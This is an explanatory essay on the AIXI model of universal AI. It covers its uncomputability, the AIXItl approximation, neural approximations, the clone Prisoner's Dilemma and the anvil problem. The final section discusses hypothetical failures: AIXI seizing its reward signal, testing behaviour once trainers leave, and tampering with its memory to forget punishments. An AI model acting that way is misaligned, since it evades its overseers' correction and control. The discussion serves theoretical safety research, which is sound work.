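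AIXI's choice can depend on whether a single program ever prints anything. In the toy world with two buttons, starting with left was worth 19/64 and starting with right 12/64. If we add a 3-bit program D, it has a weight of 8/64. D reads the agent's first action and then computes for a very long time. If D ever prints, it behaves like B, which rewards only right. Starting with right is then worth 28/64 and starting with left 27/64, so AIXI presses right. If D never prints, it adds nothing to either value, and AIXI presses left.

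Someone who imitated AIXI by running all the programs for longer and longer would recommend left until D printed, and right from then on. The recommendation is eventually correct whether or not D ever prints, but until D prints, nobody can tell whether left is the final answer.

### What a computer can at least approach

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how far beyond computation each part of the theory lies. A function f is computable if a program can return its value and stop. It is *limit computable* if a program φ can produce an endless series of preliminary answers that converge on the value:

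$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x).$$

One can interrupt such a program at any time and take its latest answer. The answer will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. Ordinary computers cannot approximate anything harder than this without an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as whether a given program ever stops.

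Logicians rank these harder questions by how they are stated, and each switch between "there is" and "for every" raises a question one level. "This program stops" means there is a step at which it stops, so a finite run can confirm it. "This program prints forever" means that for every number n there is a step at which it prints its nth symbol. No finite run can confirm that, and not every failure would show up in a finite run.

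Solomonoff's predictor is limit computable. A computer can run more and more programs and add up the weights of those that print a given history. This sum never decreases, so it approaches the true total from below. The probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two such totals, so the computer's estimate of it may rise and fall many times as it converges.

Ties make AIXI's choice of action harder to compute. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either is equally good, but the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other, so the recommended action never settles. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best. With a fixed lifetime, this version of AIXI is limit computable. The margin can shrink towards zero over time.

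Another difficulty arises when the agent's lifetime is infinite. Hutter's original definition for that case counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever, and it is very hard to determine which futures do. It also ranks some actions oddly. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless world with no further reward. The original definition ranks the second action higher. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts each reward as it arrives, so it ranks the first higher. With the revised definition, a computer can also once again approximate a nearly optimal agent.

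| Agent | Exact choices | Choices within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent for a known, computable, never-ending environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, endless life, original definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above |
| AIXI, endless life, revised definition | At most one level above | Limit computable |

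The known lower bounds are weaker than the upper bounds in the table. Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable and that finite computation therefore cannot approximate it. Their proof covers only an infinite lifetime under the original definition, on a universal machine they construct for the purpose. For every universal machine, they prove only that exact AIXI is not computable. Hutter's phrase "only asymptotically computable" is therefore right for nearly optimal choices over a fixed lifetime, the case he mostly discusses.

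The proof that no choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable is by contradiction. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, an environment could run that program. The environment could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight in AIXI's prior, say 1/1,000. As AIXI follows its own policy, it receives only zeros and learns to expect more of them, until its expected future reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) falls below 1/1,000. But the expected reward for deviating is still at least 1/1,000, because the environment that rewards deviation has fitted every percept so far and has therefore lost no weight. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

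Because AIXI is uncomputable, no single program can return the right policy for every lifetime it is given as input. For any one lifetime, though, AIXI's choices fit into a finite table, which some program can print.

### AIXItl: proofs and a vote

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers candidate programs for agents instead of evaluating AIXI's sum over programs for environments. In each cycle, a candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. The correct value depends on the Solomonoff prior, so it cannot be computed, but a finite proof can still show that a candidate never overestimates it.

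Before its first cycle, AIXItl checks every string up to a chosen length for valid proofs, in first-order logic, that a candidate never overestimates its expected reward. It keeps the candidates that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits. The search time grows exponentially with the maximum proof length, but AIXItl runs the search only once.

In every cycle, AIXItl then runs each surviving candidate for at most t steps. It assigns an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action to any candidate that has not produced an output by then. AIXItl performs the action of the candidate with the highest estimate, no matter how many candidates favor another action. The proofs make it safe to rely on the highest estimate. Without them, a useless program could be selected every time by outputting an enormous reward estimate.

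Hutter gives the computation time per cycle as order t·2<sup>l</sup>, because there can be about 2<sup>l</sup> candidates and each may run for t steps. For l = 100, the length of about twelve typed characters, 2<sup>l</sup> is roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need some 40,000 years per cycle to run each candidate for a single step. A mailing-list contributor, quoted in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* on Hutter's website, described this as the overhead of trying every other program before finding the best one. Another thought the exponent could be small enough for human-level AI on silicon, but gave no calculation.

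Hutter summarises the optimality theorem by saying that AIXItl is "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent within the limits t and l. The word "effectively" matters because the theorem compares estimates. At every point, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any rival within the limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. The theorem does not cover a brilliant program without such a proof, and it guarantees little about one whose provable estimates are far too low. It also does not rule out AIXItl failing against a copy of itself, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's clone game.

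### Approximations that run

Practical approximations of AIXI consider only some of its hypotheses. Joel Veness and colleagues introduced one, MC-AIXI, in 2011. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes it as a context-tree mixture combined with Monte Carlo planning. Each hypothesis in the mixture is a tree that predicts the next symbol from the last few, and how many it uses depends on what those symbols are. Context-tree weighting averages over all such trees up to a given depth without listing them. The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of going through them all. It learned small games without being given the rules, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view. Leike and Hutter called such applications "impressive" in 2015.

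The restriction is still severe. A short program can generate the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and so on, where each gap between 1s has one more 0 than the last. But a tree that uses only the previous 20 symbols cannot predict the next 1 once the gaps exceed 20, because those symbols are then all 0s.

Neural networks have made it possible to approximate a much broader mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs for a small universal machine with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol. The limits on steps, program length and output remove the infinities that make Solomonoff's predictor uncomputable. A network's predictions would converge on this truncated Solomonoff prior if the network could represent it and training found the best settings.

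Larger networks came closer, and they all predicted the programs' outputs better than a rough benchmark that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from the programs themselves. In a separate experiment, networks trained on data from random context trees matched context-tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such data. Training on random programs also made transformers, the type of network used in language models, slightly more accurate at tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

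Later experiments tested models on real data. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random symbols through randomly initialised networks to give the symbols structure, then trained a transformer on the result. The transformer predicted six simple datasets it had never seen, always better than chance and sometimes better than a simple statistical model that learned from the same context. Larger transformers made better predictions.

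Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let one network choose the programs on which another network, the learner, trained. The first network earned reward for choosing programs that extended what the learner had recently learned. With more computation, the learner's predictions of text, images, speech and melodies improved along a regular curve. It had trained on none of these, although Cowsik and colleagues did use text and DNA to choose training settings. The learner improved much more slowly when its programs came from a fixed universal prior. A Solomonoff-style prior is therefore a usable but inefficient source of training data, at least at this scale.

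These results concern prediction, and good prediction is weak evidence that a network weights all programs by their length, as Solomonoff proposed. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) fairly objects that any sufficiently general predictor would exploit statistical regularities.

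A network may also come very close to the ideal on average and still be far from it in particular worlds. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove this with a predictor that copies the ideal mixture except after one rare opening sequence. Say that the mixture gives this sequence a probability of one in a million, and that the predictor replaces its next 1,000 predictions with coin tosses. Its expected extra loss is at most 0.001 bits, which no ordinary test would reveal. In a world that always begins with that sequence, it makes 1,000 blind guesses. In general, if the average extra loss is η, the error in an environment of complexity K can be as large as a multiple of

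$$K+\eta\,2^{K},$$

while the exact predictor's error grows only in proportion to K.

Suwandi shows that planning can make this worse. An agent picks the actions its model rates best, and these may be the actions about which the model is wrongly optimistic. If the agent's plan leads to situations that were 50 times rarer in training, the possible error can grow 50-fold. Both results show that an agent can almost match AIXI on the usual measure of prediction and still choose very different actions. They describe the worst case, and neither shows that real networks have such blind spots.

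*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which approximates AIXI's planning by replacing the exhaustive search through future actions with a weighted mixture of policies. A policy gains weight when it correctly predicts the agent's actions.

### Whether an impossible agent can be intelligent

We can ask whether AIXI is intelligent even if it cannot exist. An argument that it isn't intelligent because it cannot exist would equally show that it isn't stupid. Hutter and Yudkowsky are both discussing what would happen if something chose its actions by AIXI's rule. They can do so because the rule has a definite answer for every history (apart from ties), even though no program can find it. AIXI's definition is consistent, unlike that of a largest prime number.

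The argument is stronger if one asks what kind of world could contain AIXI. A machine that ran AIXI would be an uncomputable process, so no program could generate a whole world that included it. Since all of AIXI's hypotheses are programs, none of them could be true of that whole world, though AIXI could still predict its surroundings if those were computable. If AIXI existed, then, its assumption that the world is computable would be false. This makes the thought experiment more awkward than its users tend to admit, but it does not show that AIXI would choose badly.

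A defender can instead treat AIXI as a standard. Engineers compare real engines with an ideal engine that nobody can build, which is useful because they can calculate the ideal efficiency and see how far short a real engine falls. Leike and Hutter require only that a perfect agent be limit computable, since an ideal that no computer could even approach would be useless for guiding research. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the requirement and gives a version of BayesExp, the agent with added exploration, that also meets it.

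Nearly optimal AIXI passes this test, but it is still a poorer standard than the ideal engine, because nobody can calculate how far a given agent falls short of it and approaching it by brute force is hardly practical. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computation that brute-force methods need would grow very rapidly for only linear gains in the Legg–Hutter score. As a standard, AIXI is mainly useful for proving things about whole classes of agents.

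AIXI ranks first among agents only when the score is limited to computable environments and uses AIXI's own prior. The same formula can be written with hypotheses that use a halting oracle. The resulting agent is just as well defined, and it would do better in worlds that contain such oracles. Some defenders therefore overstate the case when they call AIXI the most intelligent agent that anyone could formalise.

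### The mathematics package

Another objection is that the formula, even if accepted, contains no intelligence. Running it, even on a planet's worth of computers, would require an extremely powerful "mathematics package" to make the calculation tractable. That package would have to pick up tricks, read books and apply a theorem it had come across. On this view, the package would be the intelligent part, and the formula would only be a loop that tries everything. By the same reasoning, one could write a loop over all possible brains and claim that raising the dead was now just an engineering problem.

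The comparison with raising the dead is unfair in one respect, because a loop over all possible brains has no way to recognise the right one, while AIXI's formula includes a test. It drops any program that contradicts the observed history and ranks actions by expected reward. This is why researchers can measure progress on prediction, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did when they compared their networks with context-tree weighting.

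Supporters of AIXI reply that the package needs to be efficient, not clever. Context-tree weighting supports this for a narrow class of hypotheses, because it replaces an enormous sum with a few lines of arithmetic that nobody would call intelligent. For the full class, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient prediction in Solomonoff's style would follow if a computer could feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. The package could then consist of one precisely defined subroutine, which would not need to read any books. But there is good reason to doubt that such a subroutine exists, because it could also distinguish truly random numbers from the pseudorandom ones that modern encryption relies on.

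The neural approximations offer some support to both sides. The training procedure is simple and repetitive, as the supporters would expect. But it produces a network that predicts new data using learned shortcuts, which the formula doesn't provide. Cowsik and colleagues' comparison also suggests that choosing which programs to learn from matters a great deal, while the formula doesn't have to choose because it includes all of them.

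The objection is therefore right about AIXI as a plan for building a machine, because most of the work would lie in finding shortcuts, and the formula gives little help with that. The objection is weaker against AIXI as a definition. Exact AIXI's choices follow from a completed sum, so there are no shortcuts that could be the real source of its intelligence. Calling those choices unintelligent requires the further premise that intelligence consists in finding good answers with limited resources, and the Legg–Hutter score doesn't include that condition.

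## Whether AIXI can recognise a copy of itself

In 2003, Yudkowsky presented the clone game on the artificial general intelligence (AGI) mailing list. He designed it to expose a failure that more computing power would not fix. In the game, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and each player must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

He was attacking a claim that people on the list took seriously. Ben Goertzel, then developing an AI system called Novamente, had written that AIXItl would provably be as intelligent as any other program up to its length limit, within constant factors. His message is in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. If a human mind could run as a program within AIXItl's limits, AIXItl should therefore do about as well as that human at anything.

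### A challenge scored by reward

Yudkowsky promised a counterexample that would seem fair, be physically possible to set up, and resemble important real-world situations. Only reward would count as success, so AIXItl could not lose just for being unfriendly. A human with AIXItl's resources would win by ordinary reasoning, and AIXItl would lose because it could not reason that way.

Legg guessed that the challenge would involve Gödel sentences, which are true mathematical statements that a given consistent formal system cannot prove. One could show AIXI a series of statements, including some Gödel sentences, and reward it for correctly identifying the true ones. Legg doubted this guess because it sounded too much like Roger Penrose, the physicist who argues from Gödel's theorem that human understanding goes beyond computation.

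Yudkowsky replied that he meant something else. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the system can prove that much itself. People accept the sentence because they also believe the system is consistent, since nobody has yet found a contradiction. AIXItl can make the same kind of induction from experience. If it lost reward over a Gödel sentence, it would look for a more complex rule and eventually learn whatever procedure the examiner used to mark the answers. Yudkowsky expected it to beat humans with the same resources at this contest, so he needed a task that AIXItl could not learn through practice and reward.

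Goertzel did not believe that any physically realisable problem was easy for humans but impossible for AIXI even in principle, though he said he had not thought very hard about AIXI or AIXItl. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI was a good test of people's intuitions because its definition was complete, so nobody could defend it by appealing to a feature it would have later, as defenders of an unfinished system always can. His example was Bill Hibbard, who had answered an objection to learning from reward alone by saying that the objection ignored the algorithm for crediting earlier actions with later rewards. Yudkowsky claimed to have seen at once from AIXI's formula that AIXI could not handle what he called "Golden correlations".

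### One move against a copy

Suppose the game has these payoffs for the agent, and the copy faces the same table from its own side:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If the agent thinks the copy will cooperate with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so the agent defects whatever p is. The copy runs the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1.

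Yudkowsky's view is that the calculation is wrong to hold p fixed while the agent compares its options. The copy will do whatever the agent does, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. An agent that recognises this cooperates and gets 3.

In *Re: Status of Superrationality*, a May message to the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky (2003) called the principle behind this the Golden Law. It holds that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes return identical or correlated outputs wherever they run. It also advises an agent to choose as if it controlled the output of the whole decision process, not only the one physical machine running it.

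He was answering Hal Finney, another member of that list, who had reported the consensus among game theorists that cooperating is irrational even though cooperators end up with more. Finney compared the case with Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars to what the closed box already holds, but people who take only the closed box tend to leave with a million. Yudkowsky said he disagreed with the game theorists about both problems, and that any sane person outside game theory would give the same answers he did.

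Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in several of these discussions, had raised a similar doubt on the AGI list. He understood that game theorists did not generally accept "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating because an equally rational opponent will reason the same way. Yudkowsky replied that Dai had already stated the right rule, which was to weight each possible state of the world by its probability given the choice being made.

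Unlimited computing power does not settle this dispute. Suppose AIXI could simulate its copy and see the copy's next move before making its own. If the copy were going to cooperate, AIXI would defect and expect 5. If the copy were going to defect, AIXI would still defect and expect 1. AIXI defects in both cases, and so does the copy. A perfect model of its opponent therefore does not help AIXI if it treats the opponent's move as already fixed.

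### A copy that no hypothesis can simulate

Hutter had claimed a year earlier that AIXI makes optimal decisions in any environment, assuming only that the environment comes from a computable probability distribution (quoted in Dai 2002, *Re: decision theory papers*). His early work listed prisoner problems among the tasks it covered. Dai objected that maximising reward need not achieve the goals the reward is supposed to represent. A copy of AIXI raises a different problem, because an environment that contains one seems to violate the assumption of computability.

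Leike and Hutter show that no program computes AIXI's policy, so an environment containing a working AIXI would not be computable. The difficulty for AIXItl is computation time, because a copy needs about 2<sup>l</sup> times as many steps per cycle as any candidate program inside AIXItl gets. These obstacles seem to imply that the guarantees about learning lapse and that neither agent can learn what its copy will do.

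That conclusion is premature, because a hypothesis only has to predict percepts, and it can do so without simulating whatever produces them. A very short program can express "the other player does what I do" by reading the agent's action and printing a reward of 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. AIXI's definition permits such a program, since every hypothesis reads each cycle's action before printing that cycle's percept. The program need not mention another player, and it could equally describe a machine with two buttons, one of which gives a larger reward.

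This mirror hypothesis survives every round of the clone game. Two exact copies with the same history make the same move, provided that they also break ties in the same way, so they go on receiving the same percepts. The earlier bound on prediction errors therefore applies. If the mirror program is 30 bits long, AIXI can give the actual percept a probability of one half or lower at most 30 times, however long the game lasts. The copy's uncomputability does not matter here. (For a single finite lifetime, a program could also store the copy's moves in a table, but the mirror program is far shorter.)

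However, good prediction does not guarantee cooperation. If both copies defect from the start, AIXI soon predicts defection correctly in every round. The hypothesis that the other player always defects then fits the record as well as the mirror hypothesis does. The two differ only in what they predict would happen if AIXI cooperated, which it has never done.

### What repeated play could teach

AIXI will try cooperating when the information seems worth the risk. Suppose it has defected so far and takes only these two hypotheses seriously, with a share w for the mirror hypothesis and 1 − w for the constant defector. There are n rounds left. Defecting throughout pays n under either hypothesis. If AIXI cooperates once to see what happens, it gets 3 in that round and in every later one under the mirror hypothesis, or 3n in total. Under the other hypothesis it gets 0, goes back to defecting, and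 ends with n − 1. The experiment is worthwhile if

$$3nw+(n-1)(1-w)>n,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w>\frac{1}{2n+1}.$$

With 100 rounds left, a share of about half a per cent is enough for AIXI to cooperate, but with one round left the share must exceed one third. The copy makes the same calculation and cooperates in the same round, so both get 3. This permanently rules out the hypothesis that the other player always defects.

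Mutual cooperation makes a rival hypothesis plausible, that the other player will now cooperate whatever AIXI does, in which case defecting would yield 5 per round. Let n be the number of rounds left and v the mirror hypothesis's share of the two hypotheses' combined weight. Cooperating throughout yields 3n. A trial defection lowers that total by 2 if the mirror hypothesis is true and raises it to 5n if the rival is true, so AIXI defects if v is below n/(n + 1). With 100 rounds left, it defects unless it is already about 99 per cent sure of the mirror hypothesis. The copy again defects at the same time, so both get 1, learn that their opponent is not an unconditional cooperator, and go back to cooperating.

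The trial defection is also evidence against tit for tat, in which a player repeats its opponent's previous move, because tit for tat would still have cooperated in the round in which AIXI first defected. A program that stores the other player's moves as a fixed list can still fit the observations, but it generally needs extra bits to record each change of move. The mirror program doesn't need those bits because it copies the changes from AIXI's own actions. In the final round of this simplified game, AIXI cooperates if the mirror hypothesis has a share above one half.

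So repeated play can teach cooperation, which weakens Yudkowsky's example considerably but does not prove that AIXI would learn to cooperate. The full mixture contains infinitely many other programs, including some that punish a single act of cooperation forever. If AIXI had a dogmatic prior with "always defect" as the dogma, both copies could defect for life. The exact symmetry is also fragile, because if one copy sees a different number on its screen, the two histories differ and the copies may choose different moves.

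*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a forum post, describes a further obstacle for AIXItl. In its example game, the player sees a random-looking 512-bit string h and presses 0 or 1. Pressing 1 always pays a dollar. The player then sees a 256-bit string s whose SHA-512 hash is h. SHA-512 is a standard function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A person would ignore the strings and press 1. A learner that dropped every hypothesis that could not compute s from h in the available time would also drop the correct rule about the buttons.

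The clone game would raise the same problem if each player could watch its copy's calculations, because no program within the limits could predict them. The problem does not arise if the players see only the moves and scores, because the mirror program predicts both. Hutter's AIXItl also works differently from the learner just described. It ranks candidates by reward estimates that have short proofs, so the result of either game depends on which proofs exist. Knowing how much computation it takes to simulate the copy is not enough to determine that.

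### The first move

The charge is stronger when the game has only one round. A commenter on LessWrong objected that AIXI is a learning agent, and that nobody should expect such an agent to do well at a single game without practice. A human who wins that game has had a lifetime of practice, so for a fair comparison AIXI should also have a long history, including experience of how copied machines behave.

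What AIXI then does depends on how much weight its history has given to the mirror hypothesis. If the other live hypotheses together give the copy a fixed probability p of cooperating, AIXI cooperates when

$$\frac{w}{1-w}>\frac{1+p}{2}.$$

For p = 1/2, the mirror hypothesis needs a share of more than 3/7.

A person can be nearly certain before the first move that her opponent will act as she does, if she knows that identical machines with identical inputs give identical outputs and learns that she and her opponent are two such machines. AIXI can also learn this general fact about machines, but it cannot apply it to itself in the same way, because in none of its hypotheses does a machine produce its actions. A program can still contain the rule "the device across the table outputs whatever arrives on my action channel", but AIXI has to treat that as a separate law of its world, which takes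 extra bits to specify, whereas the person can infer it from what she already knows about copies. This is a real limitation, but it does not mean that AIXI is unable to cooperate with a copy.

### Treating an action as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study the more general case of an agent whose environment contains hidden information about it. The agent's own action may then be evidence about a hidden state s. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should use that evidence when it chooses. With h for the history so far, a causal agent predicts the percept e after action a by

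$$\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a),$$

while an evidential agent uses

$$\sum_s \mu(s\mid h,a)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a).$$

The formulas differ only in the first factor, where the evidential agent conditions its belief about s on the action a it is considering.

This framework can imitate the clone game if s is the copy's move. Suppose the copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and the agent's move matches the copy's 99 per cent of the time. The causal agent values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it defects. The evidential agent values them at 2.97 and 1.04, so it cooperates. Everitt and colleagues warn that the framework does not really capture a game against one's own source code. In that game the two moves match for a logical reason, but the framework's diagrams represent only causes.

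AIXI can choose as either an evidential or a causal agent would, depending on whether its hypotheses link the other player's move to its own. Everitt and colleagues prove that the evidential and causal formulas agree whenever there is only one possible hidden state. The mirror hypothesis is such a model, because the reward depends on the agent's action and on nothing hidden. An AIXI that is sure of this hypothesis cooperates, as an evidential agent would. But AIXI does not change how much weight it gives each hypothesis when it considers an action. If it is unsure whether the other player will cooperate regardless or defect regardless, it treats its own move as no evidence for either and defects, as a causal agent would.

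An agent that acts many times can treat only its next action as evidence, which Everitt and colleagues call action-evidential, or everything it would do in the future, which they call policy-evidential. The distinction makes no difference for a causal agent. Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents (action-evidential, policy-evidential and causal) and tried them on versions of Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis problem. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant and does not cause infection, but it is evidence of being infected.

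| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Does not sign, one box | Does not sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Does not look, one box | Does not look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Does not pet | Does not pet | Pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Sees doctor, does not pet | Avoids doctor, does not pet | Sees doctor, pets |

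The contract costs $300,000 and commits the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the offer comes before the prediction, the causal agent signs and ends up with $700,000 if the prediction is right. The evidential agents get $1,000,000 without signing. In the second version with the kitten, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it is the kind of agent that would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and does not go to the doctor.

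Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by "whether you win", meaning how much utility the agent gets. By that standard, the evidential agents do better at Newcomb's problem and the causal agent does better at the kitten problem, so Everitt and colleagues accept neither theory as the final answer. The result is also a reason to be cautious about repairing AIXI by making it treat every correlation with its own actions as a form of control. AIXI would then cooperate with its copy, but it might also refuse to pet the kitten. Later variants of AIXI that predict their own actions face the same problem.

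### Are the games cherry-picked?

A commenter on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky's circle graded minds on cherry-picked games, such as Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that for every game that rewards the ability to recognise a copy of oneself, there are others in which it does not help or even does harm. Another commenter replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an obscure choice, because it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation, and that a decision theory has to handle its critical edge cases.

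The reply is right about the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but the version against an exact copy is much more unusual. A small change to the payoffs also removes the advantage of recognising the copy. If both players get 3 for choosing differently and 0 for choosing alike, two exact copies with the same percepts always get 0, even if they understand the situation perfectly, while two strangers who toss coins get 3 half the time.

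The clone game also gives each contestant a different environment, because the human plays against a human and AIXItl plays against AIXItl. The Legg–Hutter score uses the same environments for every agent, so AIXI could lose to its copy without dropping in rank on that score. Someone who thinks an intelligent agent should cooperate with its copies has to add this requirement to the definition, and the game alone does not justify adding it.

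The best answer to the charge of cherry-picking is that such situations may become common. Yudkowsky told Dai that he expected superrational cooperation to matter far more among superhuman minds than among people. An AI may often meet exact copies of itself, which people almost never do, because anyone can copy a program. Everitt and colleagues give the same reason for studying agents that face copies or predictions of their own decisions, since agents that run the same source code could cooperate without arranging it beforehand. They add that problems like Newcomb's arise wherever someone can predict an agent somewhat better than chance, as employers do when they judge how far to trust their employees. They also say that reading an AI's source code would make such predictions much easier.

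## Whether AIXI can learn that it has a body

An agent that computes outside its environment has no hypothesis in which a falling object ends its computation. Bensinger illustrates this difficulty, the anvil problem, with a story in which AIXI controls a robot, runs on a computer of unlimited power, and is rewarded for scientific discoveries. It does so well that its makers let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. AIXI has to connect its choice with the machine it runs on, rather than with another machine's output as in the clone game.

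People often conflate three claims about this problem: that AIXI will destroy itself, the weaker claim that nothing guarantees it won't, and that AIXI can never represent its own destruction, however much it learns. An argument for one of these often doesn't support the other two.

### Three symptoms

Bensinger calls the anvil problem *immortalism* and considers it one of three symptoms of the Cartesian boundary. AIXI assigns probabilities to what its camera will show after the anvil lands, but it does not consider the possibility that it will no longer exist to receive the image.

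Bensinger uses the term *preference solipsism* for the symptom that AIXI's only goal is to maximize the reward arriving on its own input. A well-informed AIXI might therefore seize the reward signal instead of doing what its makers wanted. Bensinger points out that dropping the anvil is a mistake by AIXI's own standards, but seizing the reward signal isn't.

The remaining symptom is that AIXI fails to improve itself. It may learn everything about its robot's computer, including that an anvil would crush it, without learning that its own reasoning depends on that computer. It would then see no point in upgrading the computer to reason better, and would not see a flat battery as a threat to its mind.

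In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger contrasts AIXI with a person deciding whether to take an unfamiliar hallucinogen. She can study what the drug does to other people and expect similar effects on herself, because she thinks her brain is like theirs. AIXI can model people's brains as well as she can, but it has no hypothesis in which AIXI is the same kind of thing as those brains.

### Whether death takes extra bits

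Bensinger argues that even AIXI's extreme skill at finding patterns won't teach it that an anvil could destroy it. Any program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then halts is longer than the same program without the instruction to halt. AIXI has never seen its percepts stop, so it has no evidence for the longer program. Similarly, someone who burns and cuts himself in several unlikely ways while making toast may expect another injury, but he won't expect the universe to end the next time he uses the toaster.

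This argument is weaker than it looks. After a long life in a robot, the shortest program that fits AIXI's history may well be a simulation of physics plus a rule for reading percepts off certain wires. That program needs no extra instruction to make the wires go dead when the anvil crushes the camera, whereas a program in which the pictures continue needs an exception. A commenter under Bensinger's essay argued along these lines, and another replied that every serious hypothesis must already single out AIXI's hardware, because the percepts come from there. But a program can specify where to read the percepts without also specifying that they continue after that hardware is destroyed.

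AIXI can have good reason to expect its normal stream of percepts to end, but little idea of what comes afterwards. The rule for reading percepts must still produce something when the wires are gone, and AIXI may not be able to tell from its experience whether that will be a blank, noise or something else.

### Punishment, pain and sensors

Bensinger attributes most of the proposed repairs to Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Her main proposal is to train AIXI with a reward button and a punishment button. The trainers lower its reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and a little more with each step towards the rim of a volcano. Xia argues that after eight examples, an agent that generalises as well as AIXI should recognise a ninth danger by itself.

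Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish, not what would destroy it. If a danger is unusual, AIXI may correctly predict that the trainers won't notice it. Small punishments also won't deter an agent that suspects a huge reward lies at the bottom of a cliff. A punishment big enough to deter it might have to equal all the reward it could otherwise collect, and avoiding that punishment could then dominate everything AIXI does. AIXI would also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button. Once the trainers leave, it has a reason to test whether the edge of the cliff is still unpleasant, and it will find that it isn't. And if AIXI tampers with its own memory, it may forget the punishments.

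Pain sensors can lower AIXI's reward when no trainer is present. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter on AIXI, points out that anyone who puts AIXI in a robot has to build a reward mechanism anyway. They can wire it to lower the reward whenever a sensor detects damage, which works even if AIXI doesn't know what a body is. Like human nerves, these sensors can't protect against a danger that kills without warning.

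Other commenters asked how much of human caution comes from understanding and how much from pain. Some people who feel no pain poke themselves in the eye until they go blind, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on injured feet until they lose their legs to infection, even though they know they have bodies. One parent said his children would have died or maimed themselves long ago if nobody had watched them. These examples are good evidence that a correct view of oneself isn't enough for survival, but they don't show that AIXI can do without one.

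Bensinger accepts the comparison with children and says the key question is whether AIXI ever grows up. Every learner makes some mistakes because it lacks data, and more data will correct them. He thinks AIXI also makes mistakes because of its prior, and that these will persist however much data it gets.

He rejects several other repairs for this reason. Engineers could hold a magnet to one fuse after another to show AIXI which of its arms slows down. In his view, AIXI would learn the correlation but still assume that its memory would stay intact, as it would with a sensor pointed at its memory. They could add a special symbol for death and delete every hypothesis in which anything follows it. But AIXI would never have seen the symbol, so it would have no reason to expect it after being hit by an anvil. Or they could delete every hypothesis that predicts reward after a fatal accident, but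 then they would have to list in advance every picture a camera might show just before one.

### What AIXI could learn by watching itself

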